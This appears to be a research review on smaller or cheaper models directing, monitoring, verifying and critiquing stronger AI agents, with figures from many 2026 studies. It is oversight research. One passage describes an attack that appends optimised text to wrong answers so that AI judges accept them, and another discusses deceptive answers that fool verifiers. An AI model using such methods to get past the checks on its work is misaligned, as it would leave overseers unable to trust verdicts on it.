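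The 8B model also beat Maverick on three of four benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. On the fourth, TaskBench, Maverick scored higher (80.6% to 72.8%), probably because splitting those requests into steps takes some knowledge of the subject. The small models had learned to match a description to a need, which is most of what an orchestrator does when it picks a worker. However, they never had to use the tools or judge the results, and Maverick is much weaker than the best current models.

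### The strong model in charge

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) reverses this arrangement by putting a frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, in charge of each task. A small model running on the user's own hardware searches the code, runs tests and reads documents, then sends the frontier model only short reports. Neither model gets any special training.

On 50 long programming tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol alone solved 29 at $2.11 each. It also solved 29 with a 27B helper, at $0.70 each, and solved 30 with a 2B helper, at $0.71 each. These figures exclude the cost of running the helper, which would be about $0.10 for the 27B model at commercial prices. On 694 search questions, the frontier model answered 663 correctly with or without help, and help cut its cost by 59%. The median programming task took longer with the 27B helper, at 38 minutes compared with 25 without it.

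The helpers could solve few of these tasks alone. On 30 of the programming tasks, the 27B model solved five and the 2B model none. They were useful because the frontier model gave them small jobs whose results it could easily check. To do this, the frontier model needed a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing, write the code changes itself, and check any reported fact that a fix depends on. Without this instruction, it solved only 22 tasks with the 2B helper.

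Other studies also find that small models are better at gathering information than at writing the solution. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave a strong lead agent cheap helpers to investigate the task before it started coding. This achieved 47.5% of the improvement that a team of only strong agents achieved, for 13.9% of the extra cost. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a frontier model wrote specifications and small local models wrote the code. This did not lower the frontier model's cost per verified success in either of the two experiments that compared it with working alone. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had better results when its agents rebuilt the database program SQLite. A frontier planner with cheap workers produced about the same quality as a frontier model doing everything.

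*Ask Your Advisor* studies a third arrangement, in which a cheaper model stays in charge and consults a stronger one when it is stuck. ToolOrchestra is similar, because its 8B model keeps the record of the task and calls GPT-5 as one tool among many. The model in charge has to recognise when it needs help, but the advice comes from the more capable model, so success with this arrangement does not show that a weaker model can correct a stronger one.

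### Who should direct whom

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, tested a system in which a director splits a question into smaller ones, workers search for the answers, and a fixed 32B model writes the final reply. They varied the size of the director and the workers separately. With 1.7B workers, replacing a 1.7B director with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. Enlarging the workers by the same amount then added only 2.6 points, and training the 1.7B worker produced an equal gain.

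To answer one question, the system had to identify a Scottish earl's paternal grandmother. The small director model told the worker to find the earl's mother instead of his father. The worker correctly found the mother, but the final answer was wrong, as it would have been with any worker that followed the director's instructions accurately.

Cai and colleagues gave their directors no training in delegation and never paired a small director with strong workers, which may explain why their result seems to contradict ToolOrchestra and the Conductor. Their director also had to do the hardest reasoning itself. The Conductor can avoid this by assigning the planning to its workers too. On LiveCodeBench, it often had Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the code.

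In Delegent, too, a strong model does the difficult part. Which model is nominally in charge may therefore matter less than which one does the reasoning that decides the outcome. A small trained model can direct larger ones when the main job is matching work to each model's strengths, but it is much less likely to succeed when it has to understand the problem well enough to divide it up correctly.

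The experiments also do not show that small models make the best directors. The large models that did badly in the role were only prompted, while the small ones were trained over thousands of attempts. A large model with the same training might do better still, just as the 7B Conductor did better than the 3B one.

### Training models to work under a controller

The larger models described so far all stayed frozen. A developer that can change the weights could train the steered model to respond well to steering. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) tests this with a 3B Llama model. The controllers are hand-written programs that query the model several times in different roles. For example, one has the model criticise and revise its own answer, and another has several versions of the model debate before a judge.

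Training under a single controller can make a model dependent on it. A model trained only on the debate program solved 71.9% of school mathematics problems under that program but 40.9% when it reasoned step by step. The best version of a method that trains on six controllers together averaged 73.7% across the six, compared with 71.1% for the best model trained on just one. Under new combinations of familiar roles, it averaged 70.7%, compared with 68.3%. With roles the model had never played, a different version of the method led by less than one point, and the version that did best on familiar roles scored below a model trained only to reason step by step.

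These experiments show that a model can learn to use criticism and divided work more effectively, and that some of this skill carries over to new procedures. The gains are modest, and nobody has shown that they extend to a large model directed by a small trained one. The reward was for correct answers, so it trained the model to follow a controller when doing so helped solve the problem, but not to accept corrections that would lower its score.

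## A critic that interrupts agents when it predicts failure

The Berkeley team's advisor writes to a coding agent every five steps, however the run is going. A critic that could tell when an agent was going wrong could step in only on bad runs. A study published in February 2026 tested this idea with a critic of only 0.6 billion weights. The critic predicted failure very well, but interrupting agents when it raised an alarm made them less successful in most of the tests. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) credits the study with establishing a gap between predicting agents' failures and preventing them.

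### How the critic works

The critic estimates how likely the agent's latest action is to lead to failure. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the critic gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case that ended in failure than to a randomly chosen one that ended in success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The critic scored 0.94 overall and between 0.90 and 0.98 for each agent.

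A larger critic, with 14 billion weights, predicted failure no better than the small one. The researchers trained it in four configurations, and the best scored 0.927, compared with 0.936 for the small critic. They suspect that limited variety in the training data held the larger critic back more than its size did.

When the estimated risk passes 60%, the software interrupts in one of two ways. It can undo the agent's last action and have the agent choose again, or leave the action in place and append a warning. The warning includes a critic's prediction of failure and a request to reconsider, but no reason.

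The agents were Qwen-3-8B, which has 13 times as many weights as the critic, and two much larger models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They worked on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles; 30 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that search and use tools; and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Each agent attempted each task three times with different random seeds. The published ALFWorld results cover only Qwen and GLM.

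| Success rate, % | Agent | Alone | Last action undone | Warning appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM | 70.3 | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax | 64.0 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen | 18.9 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| | GLM | 34.4 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| | MiniMax | 46.7 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| | GLM | 14.7 | 15.0 | – |

These figures come from a calibrated version of the critic, whose scores the researchers had adjusted to match how often failures occurred. The critic clearly hurt MiniMax. The paper's abstract gives the largest loss as 26 points, which is MiniMax's result on HotPotQA, but MiniMax lost 30 to 32 points on GAIA. The other two agents' losses on GAIA are less certain, because a test with 30 tasks can reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

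The largest gain was 2.8 points (5.8% to 8.6%), for Qwen on ALFWorld with warnings from the uncalibrated critic. The researchers report a p-value of 0.014, but this was the best of four variants, and the other three gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points. If that p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, correcting for four comparisons raises it to about 0.056, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

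### When interrupting pays

A simple rule explains how an accurate critic can do harm. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails when it works alone, $r$ the recovery rate (failures rescued) and $d$ the disruption rate (successes spoiled). Interrupting changes the success rate by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

This is positive only if $p\,r + p\,d > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

The critic's accuracy affects the formula only through $r$ and $d$, which also depend on how the agent reacts to an interruption. A critic could identify most failures correctly and still achieve a low recovery rate if its warnings don't improve the agent's performance.

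In a pilot on ALFWorld, the agent failed 89% of the tasks alone. Interrupting it turned 12% of those failures into successes and 56% of the successes into failures. At those rates, interrupting helps only if the agent's failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent's rate was above that threshold, so the rule predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best variant in the full run gained 2.8 percentage points.

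The pilot predicted the direction of the effect correctly but its size poorly. Qwen failed 94% of the tasks in the full run, and at that failure rate the pilot's values of $r$ and $d$ would predict a gain of about 8 points. The researchers recommend running pilots with the calibrated critic and the undo mechanism, which together gained only 1.1 points with Qwen and 0.3 with GLM.

The rule implies that interruptions that help a weak agent can hurt a more capable one. If an agent improves until it fails 30% of tasks instead of 90%, and $r$ and $d$ stay at their pilot values, the effect of interrupting goes from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 36. These rates could change, since a better agent might ignore false alarms more often, but it would have to ignore a great many of them to offset the loss.

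A high failure rate also doesn't guarantee that interruption will help. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks without interruption, yet still appeared to do worse when interrupted. In another test, Qwen wrote fixes for software bugs in a single attempt, without tools or a way to test them. It failed 90% of the time, and neither kind of interruption helped, presumably because a second try brought no new information.

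The paper's counts of recoveries and disruptions on HotPotQA and GAIA do not fit its success rates, which are the safer evidence. The counts give MiniMax a disruption rate of 35%. But its success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to 38%, so interruption must have disrupted at least 41% of its successes there, and the same arithmetic gives at least 64% on GAIA. For GLM, the counts show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear gain, but its success rate fell on GAIA and never rose on HotPotQA.

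### Harm in the first two steps

The researchers compared runs with and without the critic and found that every task the critic spoiled was an easy one that the agent would have finished correctly in its first two steps. One HotPotQA question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic interrupted, so Qwen started a search, which set off another interruption, and the run used all 18 steps without giving an answer. MiniMax was especially prone to this, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

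Some interruptions helped. Qwen first guessed *Saturday Night Live* when asked what show a presenter had hosted from 1962 to 1999. After three interruptions and some research, it found the right answer, *The Late Late Show*. In one set of 100 questions, the critic's interruptions led Qwen to succeed at 7 tasks it would have failed and to fail 11 it would have completed.

How often the critic interrupts explains only part of the difference between agents. Calibration cut GLM's interruptions from 2.5 per task to 0.7 but left MiniMax's at 2.7, which the researchers give as one reason the critic hurt MiniMax's performance more. But frequent interruptions evidently did less harm to GLM than to MiniMax. When the uncalibrated critic undid GLM's actions about 2.5 times per task on HotPotQA, GLM scored 70.3%, exactly what it scored without the critic.

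Changing the level of predicted risk that triggers an interruption did not solve the problem. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the researchers tried six levels from 40% to 90%. The best level, 70%, gave 54% success, compared with 57% without the critic. Success rose and fell irregularly across the levels, so much of the difference between them may be due to chance.

Simple rules did about as well as the critic. The critic at its standard setting gave 51% success, compared with 49% for interrupting at random equally often and 53% for interrupting only after the fifth step. The timing of interruptions, which the critic's prediction is supposed to improve, therefore made little difference on this benchmark, and most of the harm came from interrupting at all.

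The researchers recommend never interrupting in the first two steps. This is sensible where the agent usually succeeds, but it may not be safe everywhere. When the critic interrupted only late in the run, Qwen scored 5.8% on ALFWorld with warnings, the same as it did alone, and 4.3% when actions were undone. Early interruptions may produce both the benefit on hard tasks and the harm on easy ones.

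### The ceiling for a perfect critic

To find out how much a better critic could achieve, the researchers calculated the effect of interrupting only the runs that were going to fail, so that no successful run could be spoiled. They compared this with using the extra computation to complete the task twice and keep the better result.

| HotPotQA, % correct | Alone | Perfect prediction | Better of two complete runs |
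|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.0 | 64.7 (+7.7) | 68.0 (+11.0) |
| GLM | 70.3 | 75.0 (+4.7) | 77.0 (+6.7) |
| MiniMax | 64.0 | 68.0 (+4.0) | 75.0 (+11.0) |

Even a perfect critic would rescue only 11% to 18% of the failures. The agents rarely found the right answer after a bare warning or after having an action undone, so improving the predictions would help little.

Choosing between complete runs does better partly because it doesn't interrupt them. But the last column assumes someone can always tell which answer is right, and the researchers had no reliable way to do that. They tested the critic on pairs where one run had succeeded and the other had failed, keeping the run with the lower risk score. The critic chose correctly in 7 of 11 pairs with GLM and 2 of 8 with Qwen, but these are too few pairs to conclude much.

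In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a small model can make this choice. They trained a critic on about 150,000 pieces of work that coding agents had done for real users. Only 4% came with a record of how much of the agent's code remained in the final version. For the rest, the critic learned to recognise 24 signs of trouble, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults in real software, picking the attempt the critic scored highest out of eight beat a random pick by 15.9 points on the tasks where the choice could matter. Critics trained only on benchmarks were no better than chance at predicting real users' outcomes, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.48, so the February critic's 0.94 might not hold on real work either.

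An agent also can't always run a task eight times and discard seven of the results. It can do this when writing a program, but not when sending an email, because it can't take back a sent email.

### From a warning to a reason

The February study tested a very limited form of steering. The critic was trained on only a few kinds of task, and it was trained to predict failure, not to help the agent. Its message carried one bit of information. A critic that explained the problem might rescue more failing runs, but it might also disrupt more runs that would have succeeded, because a longer message can contain more errors.

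The researchers tried this once, replacing the critic's standard warning with a short comment on the task and the suspect action, written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The comment probably added little knowledge, because it came from the same model that had chosen the action.

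Training a small critic to write useful comments gives much better results. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion weights to review a coding agent's work every 5 or 10 steps. The critic checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a command that keeps failing, and suggests a direction without writing any code or commands. Both critics first learned from reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model. The 4B critic was then trained to prefer reviews that a judge had rated correct and clear.

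The trained critics raised the success of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. GPT-OSS-120B, which has 30 times as many weights as the smaller critic, gained 14.4 points. Two conditions favoured the critics. They made no comments in the first five steps, where the February study found the harm, and at least one agent, Qwen3-32B, was weak, solving only 8.8% of the tasks alone. Part of the gain may also have come from the software reminding agents to submit their work when they were running out of steps, since the agents without a critic apparently got no such reminder.

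Written feedback can still hurt a stronger agent. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2026) tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 sends corrections to a coding agent while it works. A 9B agent improved from 48.2% to 52.4%, but a more capable 27B agent fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. The rule predicts this pattern when the disruption rate stays high as the failure rate drops.

The quality of the reviewer also matters. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested an 80B agent on old data-science competitions, with five attempts at each. In the easier set, the agent's best entry beat an average of 60.8% of human competitors without comments. Comments from a 4B model trained to judge each step lowered this to 54.6%, while comments from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran its own checks on the agent's files against a list of common mistakes, raised it to 69.0%. In a separate test with one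 attempt per competition, comments every 10 turns worked better than comments every 5 or 20.

### Stopping and starting again

A small critic may be more useful if its alarm triggers a new attempt instead of a message. Wang and Lyu's team built such a system with a 0.6B monitor, the same size as the February critic. The monitor follows a coding agent and, from step 20 onward, can stop a run it expects to fail. A new run then starts with no memory of the old one. The agent can inspect and apply the stopped run's code changes, but the software labels them as unverified and doesn't apply them by default.

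A 27B agent solved 66.6% of tasks alone. The monitor was set to accept false alarms on about a quarter of the successful runs, and it caught 68% of the failing ones. When the agent restarted interrupted tasks from scratch, it solved 20.2% of those it would have failed, but failed 27.5% of those it would have solved. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and overall success was 66.8%. When the agent could reuse its earlier changes, those figures were 28.9% and 8.8%, and overall success rose to 71.8%.

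Both cases used the same monitor and alarms. Over all tasks, the plain restart had a recovery rate of about 14% and a disruption rate of about 7%, so by the rule it could help only an agent that failed more than 32% of the time. This agent failed 33.4% of the time. Keeping the earlier changes lowered the disruption rate to about 2% and the threshold to about 10%. A better response to the alarm therefore made interruption worthwhile for a fairly capable agent, which better prediction could not do. This approach used 44% more tokens than a single run. A 4B monitor was no better than the 0.6B one at catching failures, which agrees with the February study.

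An alarm can also end the run to save money. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the critic with a short list of readable rules that count warning signs over many steps. With an 8B coding agent, the rules saved 34% of the tokens and wrongly stopped 14% of the runs that needed no intervention.

### AgentTether

In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the most elaborate attempt at targeted correction, a system of the same name, on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and banks. The agent in the main experiment, Qwen3.7-max, failed 123 of 261 tasks on its first try. AgentTether then had up to three more tries to repair each failure.

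After a failed run, AgentTether looks for the decision that caused the failure, which often comes long before any visible error. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a check before closing an account, but it left the amount out of the deposit request. The deposit failed, so the account could not be closed, and the agent kept repeating the same request. AgentTether links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. A small neural network, trained on 21,143 successful runs on other kinds of work, marks steps that look unusual. A language model then reads the marked steps, identifies what went wrong and writes guidance for the next run.

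Agents often stop following guidance given at the start of a run. Zhao and colleagues checked 173 repeat runs that had received such guidance and found that 99% complied at first, 71% still did by the fifth tool call and about half by the thirteenth. AgentTether therefore also monitors the repeat run for repeated calls, actions that depart from the guidance and required steps not yet taken. It can add a correction to the result of a tool call. To limit disruption, it leaves a gap between corrections and stops most kinds of correction once the agent has done what the guidance required.

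| Tasks repaired, of 123 | Number | % |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again with no guidance | 53 | 43.1 |
| Agent reflects on its own failure | 55 | 44.7 |
| AgentTether, guidance before the run only | 74 | 60.2 |
| AgentTether, guidance and corrections during the run | 85 | 69.1 |

A specific diagnosis clearly helped more than another try or the agent's own reflections. Corrections during the run, the closest match to what the February critic did, added 8.9 points. They fixed 16 tasks that guidance alone had not, but lost 5 that guidance alone had fixed. Nearly all the benefit was in banking, where the tasks are long and the rules strict. Too many corrections seem to do harm here as well. AgentTether made about 11 corrections per task in the banking tasks that benefited, but about 29 in the three that suffered, often around an action the agent needed to take. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, corrections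 during the run added only 4.7 points in banking, because it strayed from the guidance less often.

In AgentTether, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from another company, writes the diagnoses and checks suspected departures from the guidance, so this is not a case of a small model steering a larger one. A small trained network marks unusual steps, and it seems to matter a great deal. Without it, the rest of the system repaired only 46.3% of the failures, little better than retrying with no guidance. A small model may be able to show a larger one which steps to examine even if it could not explain the mistake.

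Zhao and colleagues also avoided the main difficulty in the February study, because AgentTether used the benchmark's results to identify failed runs. In the rule's terms, $p$ was 1, and there were no first-run successes to disrupt. A bank using the system would not know which of its agent's runs had failed, so it would have to rely on a critic's predictions. Nobody has measured how many good runs AgentTether would disrupt in that case.

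### Training on the result of the interruption

Another way to improve on the February critic is to train it to predict whether a run can still be saved, rather than whether it will fail. Two runs can be equally likely to fail even if only one can still be saved. A critic that predicts failure gives both the same score, and adjusting its scores can't separate them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld by replaying an agent to a chosen point and trying each option from there: carry on, hand the task to an expert, or give up. They scored each option by rewarding success and subtracting small penalties for each step and for calling the expert. They then trained two simple predictors on the same 26 features of the run. One predicted whether the agent would fail if it carried on, and the other predicted how well the expert would do. Regret, the average loss from not choosing the best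 option, was 0.51 with the first predictor and 0.09 with the second. Among the runs most likely to fail, calling the expert was the best option in 46% and giving up was the best in 48%.

In live tests on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took the place of the expert. A controller trained on the results of intervening handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%. One that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The agents had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the help came from a much stronger model. It is unclear whether the same training would improve a critic that can only give a warning. If warnings rarely help, the best such a critic could learn is not to give them.

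### A pilot of 50 tasks

The February researchers recommend testing any critic on 50 to 100 tasks before using it. The developer runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the critic, counts the failures, recoveries and disruptions, and uses the critic only if the agent's failure rate without it is well above $d/(r+d)$. If the critic spoils a larger share of successes than it rescues of failures, that threshold is above one half, and the researchers suggest running the task more than once and choosing among the results.

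On the pilot tasks, the rule is only another way to compare two success rates, since $p\,r - (1-p)\,d$ is the difference between them. Measuring $r$ and $d$ separately helps predict what will happen when the failure rate changes, such as after an upgrade to a better agent. That prediction holds only if the new agent reacts to interruptions as the old one did, and the contrast between GLM and MiniMax suggests that it often won't. The researchers also doubt that rates measured on one kind of task would apply to another.

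A pilot of 50 tasks can reveal a large loss but is too small to confirm a small gain. If the ALFWorld pilot ran each task three times, like the main experiments, its figures correspond to about 16 rescued runs and 9 spoiled ones out of 150. A difference of 7 between counts this small could easily arise by chance. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would mean about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, which would be hard to miss.

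Luck can also distort the two rates. An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time even without the critic, and a simple comparison of runs with and without the critic would count that as a disruption. In the AgentTether experiments, up to three more tries without guidance repaired 43% of the failures. A developer can allow for this by running the agent twice without the critic and counting how many results change.

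## Weaker models that check and correct a stronger model's work

A small model that checks finished work can read the whole answer, whereas one that interrupts an agent halfway has to predict how the run will end. As a verifier, the small model accepts or rejects the answer, and the stronger model tries again after a rejection. As a critic, it writes feedback, and the stronger model revises its answer with that feedback in its prompt. Accepting or rejecting is easier than writing feedback, but the verifier's error rates limit how much verdicts can help. Feedback can exceed that limit by improving the next answer, though wrong feedback can also lead the stronger model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

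### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose a share $c$ of a model's answers to a problem is right, and the verifier accepts right answers at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. Then a share $ct$ of all answers is right and accepted, and a share $(1-c)f$ is wrong but accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

$$P = \frac{ct}{ct + (1-c)f}$$

If the model is right 30% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. If the verifier accepts only 5% of wrong answers, that share rises to 89%. If it instead accepts every right answer but still accepts 20% of wrong ones, the share rises only to 68%. A verifier should therefore be strict when the model can try again, even if it rejects some right answers.

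More attempts do not raise the limit if they are independent and equally likely to be right. Because the same verifier checks every attempt, the first accepted answer is right 66% of the time, whether it comes on the first try or the fifth. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. In the first example, going from one attempt to five raises that probability from 41% to 93%. The chance of ending up with a right answer rises from 27% to 61% and can never pass 66%. A vote among several accepted answers can do better if the wrong ones disagree with each other, but that uses information beyond the verifier's verdicts.

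*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for a verifier that accepts every right answer, and adds that an accepted answer is less likely to be right on problems the model solves less often. With the verifier from the first example, if the model solves a problem 5% of the time, an accepted answer is right only 19% of the time. Answers to easy problems are usually accepted early, so extra attempts mostly add accepted answers to hard problems, and those answers are the least reliable.

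In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples rose above 95% as more samples were drawn, but three methods of picking an answer stopped improving at around 100 samples. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also found a lasting gap between results with perfect and imperfect verifiers.

Asking the same verifier again may not help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of answers are right, and the verifier always accepts 90% of the right answers. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive, and the verifier accepts these 75% of the time. It accepts the other wrong answers 5% of the time. After one verdict, 56% of accepted answers are right. After a majority vote over very many verdicts, only 50% are, because the vote accepts virtually all the deceptive answers instead of 75% of them.

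Verifiers' measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500. With those error rates, checking can raise a model's accuracy from 30% to at most 52%. A 7B scoring model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which raises the limit to 93%. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Adding verifiers helps less than their number suggests because their errors overlap. The review cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

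These rates also depend on nobody trying to fool the verifier. In one attack the review describes, researchers searched a judge's likely outputs for text to add to wrong answers. With that text added, judges accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, although more realistic additions had a much smaller effect.

### What changes when the steered model improves

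A more capable model raises $c$, which makes accepted answers more reliable, but it also tends to raise $f$. Zhou and colleagues explain why $f$ rises. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without solving the problem. A strong model that misses a case early tends to reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves the verifier fewer contradictions to notice.

If $c$ doubles from 30% to 60%, the limit falls back to 66% only if $f$ rises from 20% to 70%. A stronger model's accepted answers will therefore usually still be more reliable than a weaker model's. But if $f$ does reach 70%, the verifier raises accuracy only from 60% to 66%, compared with from 30% to 66% before. A user who looks only at the quality of accepted answers might not notice that the verifier now adds little.

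In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking on very difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and could not identify the errors in answers from the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models also caught Claude's errors more easily than each other's.

A strong model that checks its own work may be too ready to accept its mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which of six models had written each one. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the verifier had written it. A separate checker can therefore be useful even if it is somewhat less capable.

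### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger check

A verifier can leave some answers to a more expensive check, such as a human expert. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that use the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, to accept an answer, reject it or pass it on. If the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right, the best policy has two thresholds. It rejects answers below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to the expensive check.

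The thresholds depend on how bad each mistake is. Suppose running the expensive check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one has a loss of 4. For an answer with score $W$, the expected loss is $10(1-W)$ for accepting and $4W$ for rejecting. The expected loss is lowest for accepting when $W$ is above 0.9, for rejecting when it is below 0.25, and for the expensive check in between. A user who wants fewer errors of either kind has to widen the middle band and run the expensive check more often.

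A verifier needs both calibration and what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, which means that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If a model is right half the time, a verifier that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Real scores are seldom perfectly calibrated, so the team also wrote an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user sets targets for the share of wrong answers that the policy may accept without the stronger check and the share of right answers that it may reject. The algorithm moves the thresholds after each stronger check. It also sends a few randomly chosen cases to that check even when the weaker verifier is confident, because its confident mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

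In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, GPT-4o mini proposed one digit at a time. Checking every move against the solution gave a 44.2% success rate with 5.3 checks per puzzle. The algorithm reached 43.1% with 2.9 of these checks, and the weaker verifier alone reached 33.6%. The algorithm saved fewer checks on the hardest problems in MATH, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks by the stronger verifier per problem. Always using the stronger verifier gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks. The weaker verifier's scores were less decisive on those problems and separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

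In these experiments, "weak" describes the check that costs less to run. DeepSeek-Chat scored the work of GPT-4o mini, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek-Chat was the less capable model. The more expensive check had access to the true answers. The guarantee covers only average error rates, so the policy could meet its targets even if most of its mistakes fell on the hardest cases. The main difficulty in supervising a very capable model this way is that the policy needs, at least occasionally, a check that people can trust completely.

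### Feedback from a weaker critic

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested feedback over many rounds in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*. A model tries a problem, receives feedback and tries again, up to 20 times, with its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote the feedback for GPT-5. They compared this with correctness feedback, which only indicates whether the model's last answer was right.

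On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, GPT-5 scored 93.3% with GPT-5 mini's feedback and 92.2% with correctness feedback. Tu and colleagues ran each test three times, so the difference is one answer in 90. On 200 problems from OmniMath, an olympiad-level benchmark, GPT-5 scored 74.5% with GPT-5 mini's feedback and 82.8% with correctness feedback. GPT-5 mini answered 62.5% of the OmniMath problems correctly on its first attempt, and they conclude that it was not good enough at these problems to improve GPT-5's answers.

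The AIME result is weak evidence for small critics. GPT-5 mini reached 93.3% there with its own feedback, so it was hardly the weaker model. It also reached 91.7% when it was always told its answer was incorrect. This useless feedback lowered the score by less than two points, so the test can't distinguish a good critic from a poor one.

Correctness feedback requires the answer key. On GPQA's multiple-choice questions, models that received it averaged 99.5%, presumably because they could try one option after another. All these scores also come from the best of the 20 rounds, and a user without the answers could not tell which round that was.

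*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models with a clearer difference in size. The stronger model answers, the weaker one writes a critique, and the stronger one revises once. With critiques from a 3.8B Phi-4 model, the 14B version improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On GPQA Diamond, it improved from 50.5% to 52.0%, a gain of three questions out of 198. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% of 60 AIME problems by itself, but its critiques raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

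The experiment has no condition in which the stronger model revises without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from revising at all, rather than from the critique. A test with deliberately bad critiques supports this explanation for IFEval. For this test, where possible, Jin and colleagues chose a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one in another attempt at the same problem, and reused it for all 16 attempts.

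| At least one success in 16 attempts, % | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| A new critique for each attempt | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| One random critique reused | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| One bad critique reused | 88.0 | 83.3 |

On IFEval, the model still made most of the gain when the critiques were bad. A reminder to look again may be enough when the instructions are in the prompt and the model can check them itself. On GPQA, the gain disappeared with bad critiques, so the content of the critique mattered there.

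### Training a verifier with the solutions in hand

An answer key can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where the reasoning fails. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a way to train a verifier to find the error. A model that can't find a flaw can often do so when its prompt includes a reference solution, because it then only has to compare the two. The method uses one copy of a model, with the reference solution, as the teacher, and trains a second copy to give the same verdict and feedback without the reference. During training, the second copy writes its own feedback, and the method moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The second copy also earns a reward for correct verdicts.

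To test whether a small verifier could guide a larger model, Wu and Raghunathan had a frozen Qwen3-8B attempt about 150 competition problems, each of which it solved sometimes but less than 20% of the time. The verifier read each solution and either accepted it or sent it back with feedback, for up to 20 rounds.

| Verifier | Problems solved after the final round, % |
|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 20.6 |
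| 1.7B, trained | 21.7 |
| 4B, trained | 26.4 |
| 8B, trained | 27.4 |

The trained 4B verifier achieved 85% of the 8B verifier's improvement from training. Before training, neither small verifier did better than the untrained 8B model. Other ways of training the 8B verifier worked much less well. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and having it imitate feedback the teacher had already written did not help. Using GPT-5.2 to grade its feedback made little difference.

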